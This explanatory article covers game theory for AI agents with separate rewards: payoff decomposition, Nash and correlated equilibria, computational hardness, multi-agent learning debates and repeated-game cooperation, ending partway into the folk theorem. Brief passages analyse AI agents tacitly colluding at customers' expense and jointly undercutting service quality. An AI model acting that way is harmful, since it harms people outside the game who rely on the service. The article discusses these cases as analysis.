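# Non-zero-sum games between AI agents with separate payoffs: equilibrium, bargaining, and whether training leads to cooperation or competition

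## Payoff vectors and what makes a game non-zero-sum

In a non-zero-sum game, two or more decision-makers each have their own payoff and can gain or lose together as well as at each other's expense. Examples include trade, road traffic, fishing from a shared lake and most negotiations. Chess is zero-sum because one side wins exactly what the other loses. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long used non-zero-sum games to study when self-interested parties cooperate. The same mathematics applies to AI agents that share an environment when each has its own owner or learns from its own reward.

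A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and their payoffs. Once every player has chosen an action, the outcome gives a payoff vector (u₁, …, uₙ) with one number for each player, and each player tries to raise only its own number. A strategy, which AI researchers call a policy, is a player's rule for choosing actions. A pure strategy picks one action with certainty, while a mixed strategy randomises with fixed probabilities, in which case the payoff is an average over the possible outcomes.

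### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its feasible payoffs

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested partners who must each decide whether to betray the other. In the version below, Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, and by symmetry the same is true of Column. Two players who both reason this way end up at (1,1), although (3,3) was available. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

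This is a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a tension between individual and collective rationality.

On a plot with Row's payoff on the horizontal axis and Column's on the vertical, mutual defection is at (1,1), the two lopsided outcomes are at (5,0) and (0,5), and mutual cooperation is at (3,3). Straight lines between neighbouring points form a kite, which is the convex hull of the payoff vectors. Points inside the kite are average payoffs that players can reach by randomising. For example, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the same table and shows that if Row cooperates half the time and Column a quarter of the time, Row averages 1.375 and Column 2.625. In any game, players who can randomise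 jointly, for instance by watching the same coin toss, can reach every point in the convex hull.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no feasible alternative gives one player more without giving another less. On the kite, the efficient points are the two outer edges, one running from (0,5) to (3,3) and the other from (3,3) to (5,0). Mutual defection is the only inefficient cell of the four in the table. Even exploitation is efficient, because at (5,0) Column's payoff can't rise without Row's falling. A finding that two agents "reached an efficient outcome" therefore doesn't rule out that one of them got nothing. Alternating between (5,0) and (0,5) is inefficient, because it gives each player an average of 2.5, which lies inside the kite and below the 3 each gets from steady cooperation.

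### Shared and opposed interests

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. A game whose payoffs add up to the same nonzero total in every outcome is strategically equivalent, because adding a fixed amount to a player's payoffs doesn't change its choices. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one of them wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The feasible payoffs form a line sloping down from (−1,1) to (1,−1), and every point on it is Pareto-efficient. In a common-payoff game, or team game, all players get the same payoff in every outcome, so the feasible payoffs form a line sloping up, and only the top point is efficient. The players always agree on which outcome is best, though they may fail to coordinate on it.

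The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma sum to 6, 5, 5 and 2 across its four cells. Because the total varies, the game is non-zero-sum, or general-sum. Strictly speaking, a common-payoff game is also non-zero-sum, for the same reason. Researchers use "mixed-motive" for games that contain some agreement and some conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of an online course, describes virtually all human interaction as mixed-motive.

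Many games in this class are not social dilemmas. In the stag hunt, as Garrido-Merchán sets it out, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag, anyone who hunts a hare gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets 1. Neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who is hunting the stag, so the danger comes from doubt about what the partner will do.

In a two-player game, we can measure exactly how much the players' interests agree and how much they conflict. Let A be the table of Row's payoffs and B the table of Column's. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that every such game is the sum of a team game, in which both players receive (A+B)/2, and a zero-sum game, in which Row receives (A−B)/2 and Column receives the negative of that. This split is unique. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) writes Row's payoff as C + D and Column's as C − D. Adding the two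 gives 2C and subtracting them gives 2D, so A and B determine both parts. The Prisoner's Dilemma splits as follows.

| Row's action, Column's action | Payoffs | Shared part (each receives) | Opposed part (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5, +2.5 |
| defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | +2.5, −2.5 |
| defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

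In the shared part alone, cooperating is better whether the other player cooperates (3 instead of 2.5) or defects (2.5 instead of 1). In the opposed part alone, defecting is better by 2.5 in both cases. Defecting against a cooperator therefore loses 0.5 of shared payoff and gains 2.5 of opposed payoff, a net gain of 2. Defecting against a defector loses 1.5 and gains 2.5, a net gain of 1.

So the dilemma depends on the size of the opposed stakes. If the shared part stays the same and the opposed part shrinks to less than a fifth of its original size, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. Between a fifth and three fifths, a player does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. This is the game of chicken, named after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only above three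 fifths.

The split is also useful for studying learning. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) applies it to a quantity that governs how a cloud of nearby starting points grows or shrinks as the players learn. This quantity is never negative in a zero-sum game and never positive in a team game. A mixed game behaves more like whichever of its two parts is larger.

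The split adds Row's payoff to Column's, which makes sense only if both are on the same scale. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) meets this condition by assuming that both players value outcomes in money and can pay each other. Without a common scale, the result is partly arbitrary. Doubling all of Column's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves Column's preferences unchanged, but it moves the largest shared payoff from mutual cooperation (now 4.5) to the cell where Row cooperates and Column defects (now 5).

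The term "zero-sum" has the same weakness. Doubling one player's payoffs in matching pennies means the total is no longer constant, but the players still have nothing to agree on. Such rescaling doesn't affect Pareto efficiency or how a player's own payoffs compare with each other, so these are safer to use when two AI agents have rewards that different developers wrote for different purposes.

Even when all payoffs are in dollars, a high shared payoff does not mean that both players gain. Kalai and Kalai give a small game in which the first player alone chooses between (0,0) and (−1,3). The shared part is 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (−1,3), but the first player loses 1 by choosing (−1,3) unless the second compensates them. If the second player pays the first 2, each ends up with 1.

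Kalai and Kalai note that the split also works for more than two players. Each player receives the group's average payoff plus a remainder, and the remainders sum to zero. With three players, the zero-sum part is no longer pure conflict, because two of them can win 1 each from a third who loses 2.

### Vectors that belong to a single player

Another literature uses the similar term "vector payoffs" for a different model. In *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (1956), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley considered games in which each player receives a whole vector and has to care about every component. The components are amounts of different things, such as ships, men and money, whose relative values are unknown. *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* discusses a related idea in which each player is an organisation whose internal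 factions bargain with one another.

*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ordinary games, where player i's payoff function returns one real number, from multi-objective games, where it returns d numbers, one for each of at least two objectives. In a multi-objective game, the player needs a rule to turn those numbers into a single utility, and the result can depend on whether the player applies the rule before or after averaging. The paper's example is a commuter whose utility is speed multiplied by comfort. One day's trip scores (0,2) and the next day's scores (2,0). Each trip has a utility of 0, so the average utility is 0, but the average trip is (1,1), which has a utility of 1. If players apply the rule after averaging, a Nash equilibrium may not exist, whereas an ordinary game with finitely many players and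 actions always has one.

The statistician David Blackwell introduced a further variant, now common in machine learning theory, in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). A learner plays repeatedly against an opponent and receives a vector each round. With a single-number payoff, one can ask how much the learner can guarantee itself. Vectors have no "more" or "less", as *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) explains, so Blackwell asked whether the learner can force the payoff into a chosen target set. The learner generally can't do this in one round, so the average payoff must approach the set over time. In the definition that *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) gives, the opponent is "Nature" and has no payoff, so the two sides have nothing to cooperate about.

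In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cares only about its own component of the payoff vector, so Row does not weigh its 5 against Column's 0. If a single planner chose both players' actions to maximise a weighted sum of the two payoffs, the problem would have two objectives but one decision-maker, and the strategic difficulty would disappear.

### Rewards and trained agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to increase its expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the objective is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ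 = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. With only one agent, this set-up is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

A stochastic game, or Markov game, is the same set-up with several agents. Garrido-Merchán identifies two differences. The environment responds to a joint action, made up of one action from each agent, and it returns a list of rewards, one for each agent. The agents' policies together determine each agent's expected discounted total reward, and these totals form the game's payoff vector. The infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a stochastic game with a single state. At γ = 0.9, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each agent and permanent mutual defection is worth 10.

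An agent's reward defines its component of the payoff vector in training, but the trained policy may not maximise that component. In much of economics, this mismatch can hardly arise, because payoffs are supposed to represent whatever the player prefers. If a player cooperates when the payoff table favours defection, a theorist can conclude that the table omitted something the player values. An AI agent's reward function is code, so researchers can compare it with what the agent does.

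The two diverge for several reasons. Sometimes the policy cannot represent the right strategy. The only equilibrium of matching pennies is for each player to show each side of the coin half the time. An agent that always takes its highest-valued action cannot do this, so it cycles for as long as training lasts. Training partners also change their policies as they learn, which Du and colleagues list among the basic difficulties of the field. As a result, an agent may end up well adapted to policies its partners no longer use.

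The gap can be even wider with language models, because their training rewards mostly had nothing to do with the game, and an experimenter supplies the payoff table later, in a prompt. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the language models of its time as very accommodating and not very strategic, and expects this to change because agents that resist exploitation can make money. This is a teaching text's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is a reason to doubt that a model's behaviour in a game shows what an agent maximising the stated payoffs would do.

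### What "cooperation" refers to

Researchers often report a cooperation rate, which in a two-by-two game is the share of choices labeled "cooperate". This rate is a poor measure of payoffs. When the payoffs are (0,5), half the choices are cooperative, but the player who cooperates gets nothing. The label is harder to apply in a stochastic game, where a single action such as a step to the left is neither cooperation nor defection, so researchers have to classify whole policies instead. Garrido-Merchán describes one method, which is to run trained policies against each other, record their average payoffs in a table, and check whether the table has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

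Cooperation can also mean reaching an efficient outcome, which may require players to choose the action labeled "defect". If the lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma earned 7 instead of 5, two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they get from always cooperating.

Cooperation can also mean acting jointly at the expense of outsiders. The original table could describe two shops, where "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "defect" means cutting it. Adding their customers gives each payoff vector a third component, which we can set to 0 when both prices are high, 4 when only one shop cuts its price, and 6 when both do. Mutual cooperation then gives (3,3,0), a total of 6, and mutual defection gives (1,1,6), a total of 8. Mutual defection was the only inefficient outcome for the two shops, but it is Pareto-efficient once the customers are included,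 because every other outcome leaves the customers with less. Tacit collusion, in which sellers hold prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, has this structure. It would count as successful cooperation in a study that recorded only the sellers' payoffs.

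## Equilibrium when each player maximises its own payoff

To predict what self-interested players will do, game theorists usually start with one player and hold everyone else's strategy fixed. Write π₋ᵢ for the strategies of all players except player i. A best response to π₋ᵢ is any strategy πᵢ that makes player i's expected payoff uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) as large as possible. A list of strategies π*, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if each strategy is a best response to the rest:

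uᵢ(π*ᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy πᵢ.

If no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, the list is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the only best response to anything the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and a single round ends at (1,1). Either player could gain 2 by defecting from mutual cooperation, so, as Garrido-Merchán points out, mutual cooperation is an ε-Nash equilibrium only if ε is at least 2. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs. Predicting the other player correctly doesn't help either, because defecting is the best response whatever the prediction. Most games are harder to analyse, because what is best for one player depends on what the others do.

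### Why an equilibrium always exists

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) gives a very short proof, and *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives a second one that is easier to picture.

Take any list of mixed strategies. For each player and each pure strategy a, calculate how much the player would gain by switching to a while the others stay put, and count a loss as zero. Call this gain gᵢ(a). Now shift each player towards the actions that would have been better:

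new probability of a = (old probability of a + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + the sum of player i's gains).

If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma start by cooperating, a player would gain 2 by switching to defection alone, so its new probability of defecting is 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3. If both start by defecting, a player would lose 1 by switching to cooperation alone, so its probabilities don't change.

This rule is continuous, meaning that small changes in the starting strategies cause only small changes in the result. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule that maps a set of this shape into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Nash showed that such a point is an equilibrium. At least one of the actions a player uses does no better than the player's current average, so its gain is zero. If any other action had a positive gain, the division would lower the zero-gain action's probability,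 and the point would move. At an unchanged point, all gains must therefore be zero, so no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

The proof doesn't provide a way of finding the equilibrium. Players who applied the rule over and over might never settle down.

### What two-player zero-sum games have and other games lack

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. The equilibria are also interchangeable, so if Row plays its strategy from one equilibrium and Column plays its strategy from another, the pair is again an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy also guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does. Garrido-Merchán attributes the clean guarantees for zero-sum reinforcement learning to these properties, none of which holds for games in general.

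The standard counterexample is the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where.

| | Column: opera | Column: football |
|---|---|---|
| Row: opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The game has two pure equilibria, both players going to the opera and both going to the football, and a third in mixed strategies. A player randomises only if the actions it mixes are equally good, so each player's probabilities have to make the other player indifferent. If Row chooses opera with probability p, Column expects p from opera and 2(1 − p) from football, and these are equal at p = 2/3. By the same reasoning, Column chooses opera with probability 1/3. The two then miss each other five times in nine, and each averages 2/3, which is worse for both than either pure equilibrium. The three equilibria have different payoff vectors: (2,1),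 (1,2) and (2/3, 2/3). A report that a training run "converged to a Nash equilibrium" would be true of any of them, so, as Garrido-Merchán notes, it gives little information about how well the agents did.

Equilibrium strategies in this game are also not interchangeable. Suppose two developers each compute an equilibrium and build an agent that plays its part in it. If Row's developer finds the opera equilibrium and Column's finds the football equilibrium, Row goes to the opera, Column goes to the football, and both get nothing. The mixed equilibrium strategy is also not Row's safest choice. Row can guarantee itself 2/3 by choosing opera with probability 1/3, but its equilibrium mixture chooses opera with probability 2/3 and guarantees only 1/3.

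A game's only equilibrium can leave both players worse off than another outcome would. In one example from Nash's 1951 paper, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players win 1 if they cooperate, a lone defector wins 10 from the other, and both lose 1 at the only equilibrium. Nash classed this equilibrium as a "strong solution", the strictest category in his scheme. His criteria concern uniqueness and interchangeability, not efficiency.

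### Choosing between equilibria

In the stag hunt, two players may fail to reach the best outcome even though they agree on which outcome is best. A player who hunts the stag gets 4 if the other player does too and 1 otherwise, while a player who hunts a hare always gets 3. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are therefore equilibria, although both players prefer the first.

Suppose a hunter thinks the other will go for the stag with probability p. Hunting the stag then has an expected payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, while the hare gives a certain 3. The stag is the better choice only if p is above 2/3. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets p to one half, should take the hare. Game theorists therefore call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. They call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant because it gives both hunters more.

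If the hare were worth 2 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 1/3 and the same undecided hunter would go for the stag, but the two pure equilibria would not change. To predict which one the hunters will reach, we need to know something about their beliefs, their history or how they learn, none of which is part of the definition of equilibrium.

Nash had come across the problem in another of his 1951 examples, which has two pure equilibria, worth (1,2) and (2,1). He remarks that empirical tests show a tendency towards the first. He doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that the first is less risky. If the players aim for different equilibria, the one aiming for the first loses 1 and the one aiming for the second loses 4.

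### Correlated equilibrium and the game of Chicken

Players may do better if something outside the game coordinates them, as in the game of Chicken with the payoffs below.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with the probability p that makes the expected payoff from swerving, 6p + 2(1 − p), equal to the expected payoff from going straight, 7p. This gives p = 2/3 and an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, for each driver, and they crash one time in nine.

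Suppose that a device picks one of the three crash-free outcomes, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only its own move. If both obey, each driver's average payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. We can check whether Row would obey each of its two possible instructions, and the same reasoning applies to Column.

- If the device tells Row to go straight, Row knows that Column has been told to swerve. Going straight pays 7 and swerving pays 6, so Row obeys.
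- If the device tells Row to swerve, Column is equally likely to have either instruction. Swerving pays (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight pays (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so Row obeys again.

A joint distribution of recommendations that everyone does best to follow, if the others follow theirs, is a correlated equilibrium. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. Formally, let σ be a probability distribution over joint actions a = (a₁, …, aₙ). It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every rule φ that replaces each recommended action with some action of the player's choice,

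E[uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(a)],

where E is the average over σ. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent, so that a recommendation carries no information about anyone else.

The drivers can do slightly better than 5. Garrido-Merchán works through a device that has both drivers swerve half the time and picks each of the lopsided outcomes a quarter of the time. Each driver then averages 5.25, the most that any correlated equilibrium can give both of them. A driver told to swerve expects 14/3 from either action, so has no reason to disobey. If the device had both swerve 60% of the time, a driver told to swerve would expect the other to swerve with probability 3/4. Going straight would then have an expected payoff of 5.25, against 5 for swerving, so the driver would disobey. A device that always recommended the efficient outcome (6,6) would fail for the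 same reason.

Each driver must see only their own part of the recommendation, because a driver who knew that the other was about to swerve would not swerve. A coin toss between the two pure equilibria can be public, but it gives each driver only 4.5 on average. For AI agents, Garrido-Merchán suggests using a shared random number and a table that converts it into a joint action, with each agent reading only its own entry. The agents then depend on this signal whenever they act, which rival owners may be reluctant to accept.

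Correlating the players' actions through recommendations can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player told to cooperate gains by defecting whatever the other has been told, so the only recommendation both will follow is to defect.

Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker notion. It requires only that no player can gain on average by committing to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation, so φ in the formula above must always return the same action. The two notions coincide when there are two players with two actions each, but Garrido-Merchán shows that they differ in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that a device picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability and recommends that throw to both players. Both players always tie and get 0. Committing to any one throw in advance would also average 0, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who hears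 "rock" knows that the other will throw rock too and can win 1 with paper, so it is not a correlated equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibrium matters mainly because many simple learning rules lead to it.

### How hard equilibria are to compute

A correlated equilibrium is easy to compute because its conditions are linear. In Chicken, let a be the probability that both drivers swerve, b that only Row does, c that only Column does, and d that neither does. Row obeys an instruction to swerve if 6a + 2b ≥ 7a, which simplifies to 2b ≥ a, and an instruction to go straight if 7c ≥ 6c + 2d, or c ≥ 2d. Column's conditions are 2c ≥ a and b ≥ 2d. The four probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to 1. Maximising a linear objective under such conditions is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently even when it is large. Maximising the total payoff 12a + 9b + 9c gives a = 1/2, b = c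 = 1/4 and d = 0, which is the device with an expected payoff of 5.25 for each driver.

In a Nash equilibrium the drivers must act independently, so a must equal the probability that Row swerves multiplied by the probability that Column does. Both probabilities are unknown, so the conditions are no longer linear. A linear program can still find an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but no fast method is known for games in general, and there is strong evidence that none exists.

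The evidence involves a class of problems called PPAD, which the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined largely to capture this task. Its defining problem involves a huge but finite collection of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. We are given a point that has an arrow out but none in, and we have to find another point where a path begins or ends. One must exist, because the path from the starting point can't loop back on itself and so has to stop somewhere. But we have only a short program that computes the neighbours of any given point. The number of points can be exponential in the length of the program, so following the path could take impractically long.

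PPAD consists of the search problems that can be translated into this one. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in the class and every other problem in the class can be translated efficiently into it, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Papadimitriou conjectured that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. As *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for games with four or more players, and two teams soon independently extended the result to three. Chen and Deng then proved it for two players. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the two-player proof converts any path problem into a game in which every Nash equilibrium simulates, gate by gate, the circuits that define the paths, so finding an equilibrium also finds the end of a path.

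The better-known label for hard problems, NP-complete, doesn't fit here. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that NP is a class of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to whether a game has a Nash equilibrium is always yes, so the only difficulty is finding one.

Finding an approximate equilibrium is only somewhat easier than finding an exact one. In a two-player game with n actions each, the problem stays PPAD-complete even when the permitted error ε is one over a polynomial in n. For a small fixed error, a known method has a running time that grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Rubinstein later showed, under a suitable complexity assumption, that no polynomial-time method exists for that case either.

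These results describe the worst case, and a computer can solve small tables like the ones above instantly. But the results do limit what we can expect of training, because a learning process that quickly reached a Nash equilibrium in *every* game would be a fast algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* similarly argues that if the existence of equilibria is relevant to debates about free markets, then so is the difficulty of finding them.

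### Two nearly aligned agents and a service nobody wants

A game can also have an equilibrium that is easy to find but terrible. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each agent chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its weaker part, so its quality q is the lower of the two levels. People want q to be high, but they are not players in the game. Each agent's payoff is q, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if the agents tied.

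If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and its partner gets 6. The same incentive exists at every level k above 0, where tied agents get k + 2 each and one that drops a single level gets k + 3. The undercutting stops only at 0, where each agent gets 2 and would get 0 by raising its quality. Both choosing 0 is the only equilibrium. Each undercut lowers the agent's shared payoff by 1 and raises its opposed payoff by 2.

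Economists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma. Unlike defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lowest choice isn't always best. Against a partner at 7, an agent gets 10 by choosing 6 and only 4 by choosing 0. The argument for 0 rules out choices one at a time, starting from 7. Choosing 7 is not the best response to any belief about the partner, so both agents can rule it out. Once 7 is gone, 6 is never a best response, and so on down to 0. Each step assumes that the other agent has already taken the previous one, which is a strong assumption when the agents only reason about each other. Learning agents may not need to reason at all, because once a partner actually moves to 6, the best response is 5. Conitzer and Oesterheld state that typical algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff, including Q-learning with random exploration and gradient ascent, would converge to 0.

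The bonus of 4 on a scale of 7 can be made much smaller if quality comes in finer steps. With steps of 0.01 and a bonus of 0.04, an agent that undercuts a tie by one step loses 0.01 of quality and gains 0.02 of bonus, so the agents still undercut each other until quality reaches 0, even though each agent's payoff is always within 0.04 of what people want. Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that aligning each agent with human objectives isn't enough to align the system they form together. The example is constructed and needs a bonus for being the worse of the two, but a provider that saves a little money by doing slightly less than its partner would have this kind of incentive.

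### Whether learning agents should aim for equilibrium

Garrido-Merchán observes that game theorists treat an equilibrium as a set of mutually consistent strategies, without claiming that players will reach it, while AI researchers tend to treat it as the target an algorithm should reach. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, had already objected to treating equilibrium as a target. Their main example is this game.

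| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Row: down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for Row whatever Column does, and Column's best response to down is left, so the only equilibrium is (down, left), with payoffs (2,1). But if the two play many times and Row keeps choosing up, a Column that learns from Row's choices will choose right, and both will do better, with payoffs (3,2). Row teaches Column to choose right by repeating an action that looks wrong in a single round. An algorithm designed to find the single-round equilibrium would miss this better outcome.

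Shoham and colleagues distinguish five aims that researchers had conflated: computing equilibria, describing how people or animals learn, asking which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other, designing teams that share a payoff, and designing one agent that earns a high reward among others. For the last aim, they write, "Convergence to an equilibrium is not a goal in and of itself." They would judge such an agent by its payoff against a stated class of opponents. Powers and Shoham require a near-best payoff against the opponents the designer has in mind, a safe minimum against everyone else, and good results when the agent plays a copy of itself. Shoham and colleagues still expect equilibrium to be more instructive when the game is simple and repeated many times, and they credit approximate equilibria with helping to build strong poker programs.

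The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published their article in 2007 with several replies. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, agreed that there had been "a rush to equilibrium", but defended the concept as a tool for prediction. Economists mostly want to know when play will look like an equilibrium, and which one. They added that most game theorists don't think of equilibrium as what perfectly rational players must reach. Nash had recognised that, outside zero-sum games, something has to coordinate the players' expectations. The reply by Erev and Roth (2007), *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, supports a different way to predict play, using surprisingly simple models with no foresight, which can predict how people learn in some of these settings.

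The two sides also disagreed about a rock-paper-scissors championship. Shoham and colleagues had noted that 495 people entered the 2005 event in Toronto and that the winners of such tournaments never play the equilibrium strategy, which is to choose at random. Fudenberg and Levine replied that the test should be how the whole population plays, not how the winner plays. If a third of the entrants favour each throw, the population is in equilibrium even though no individual randomises, and the tournament still produces a winner.

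Stone (2007), who worked on robot football, thought the objection didn't go far enough, and argued in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* that game theory itself is too narrow a frame for many problems. A player in simulated robot football makes decisions ten times a second, with incomplete information, among 21 other players. One can write this as a game, but the methods of the time offered little hope of finding any equilibrium. Stone also noted that teaching works only if the other side is willing to learn, so two agents that both try to teach the other to swerve in Chicken will crash.

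Fudenberg and Levine added that teaching is worthwhile only when the same agents keep meeting. In a large population where agents are matched at random, an agent that gives up payoff to influence its current opponent is unlikely to meet that opponent again soon, so maximising its payoff in the current round is close to optimal. When a fixed pair plays every round, each can try to influence what the other does later, so the natural benchmark is an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, in which a strategy can depend on all earlier play.

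## How repetition makes cooperation an equilibrium

In a repeated game, the players face the same payoff table every round. The discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of later payoffs, can also stand for the chance of another round. With that meaning, a game with γ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average.

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma use a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. A player who always cooperates gets 3 every round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

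3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14.

The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect forever does best by defecting too. An equilibrium is called subgame-perfect if its strategies would still be in equilibrium after any history of play, including histories the strategies would never produce.

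Temporary punishment can also deter defection. Compared with cooperating, an agent gains 2 by defecting once and loses 2 in each later round of mutual defection. One round of punishment is never enough, because the later loss is discounted. Two rounds are enough if γ + γ² is at least 1, which requires a γ of at least about 0.62.

When γ is below 0.5, no strategy can sustain permanent cooperation, because even permanent defection is too weak a punishment. No punishment can be harsher, since a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting. Players with γ between 0.25 and 0.5 can still take turns defecting, under threat of the same punishment. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now and 5 next round, which at these values of γ is at least as good as permanent defection.

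### A known last round

Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma breaks down if both players know which round is the last. In a game of exactly 100 rounds, defection in round 100 can't be punished later, so both players defect. Since both will defect in round 100 whatever happens before it, neither can reward or punish the other for round 99, so both defect there too. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. This argument relies on the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma having only one equilibrium. If the one-round game has several, players can sustain cooperation in earlier rounds by agreeing to finish with a good equilibrium if everyone has cooperated and a bad one otherwise.

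People often cooperate in long games with a known end, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) note in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. One explanation is that each player has a slight doubt about what the other is like. Suppose each player believes there is a 1% chance that the other will play grim trigger whatever the incentives, and payoffs simply add up without discounting. With n rounds left, defecting now earns at most 5 + (n − 1). Continuing with grim trigger earns 3n if the partner is of the committed type and at least n − 1 if not. Cooperating is better if

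0.01 × 3n + 0.99 × (n − 1) ≥ n + 4,

which is true when at least 250 rounds remain. A 1,000-round game therefore has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate for at least the first 750 rounds.

This doesn't make cooperation inevitable. Fudenberg and Maskin show that other kinds of doubt, also of tiny probability, can support any outcome that patient players could sustain in an endless two-player game, so the prediction depends on which kind of doubt is assumed.

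### The folk theorem

The range of outcomes that patient players can sustain depends on how severely they can punish each other. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can:

vᵢ = the minimum over π₋ᵢ of the maximum over πᵢ of uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's minmax payoff, the lowest the other player can hold them to, is 1, because a player whose partner defects can get 1 by defecting too. In Chicken it is 2, which a driver gets by swerving when the other goes straight. Randomising can make punishment harsher. In the battle of the sexes, Column can hold Row to 1 with a pure strategy but to 2/3 with a mixed one.

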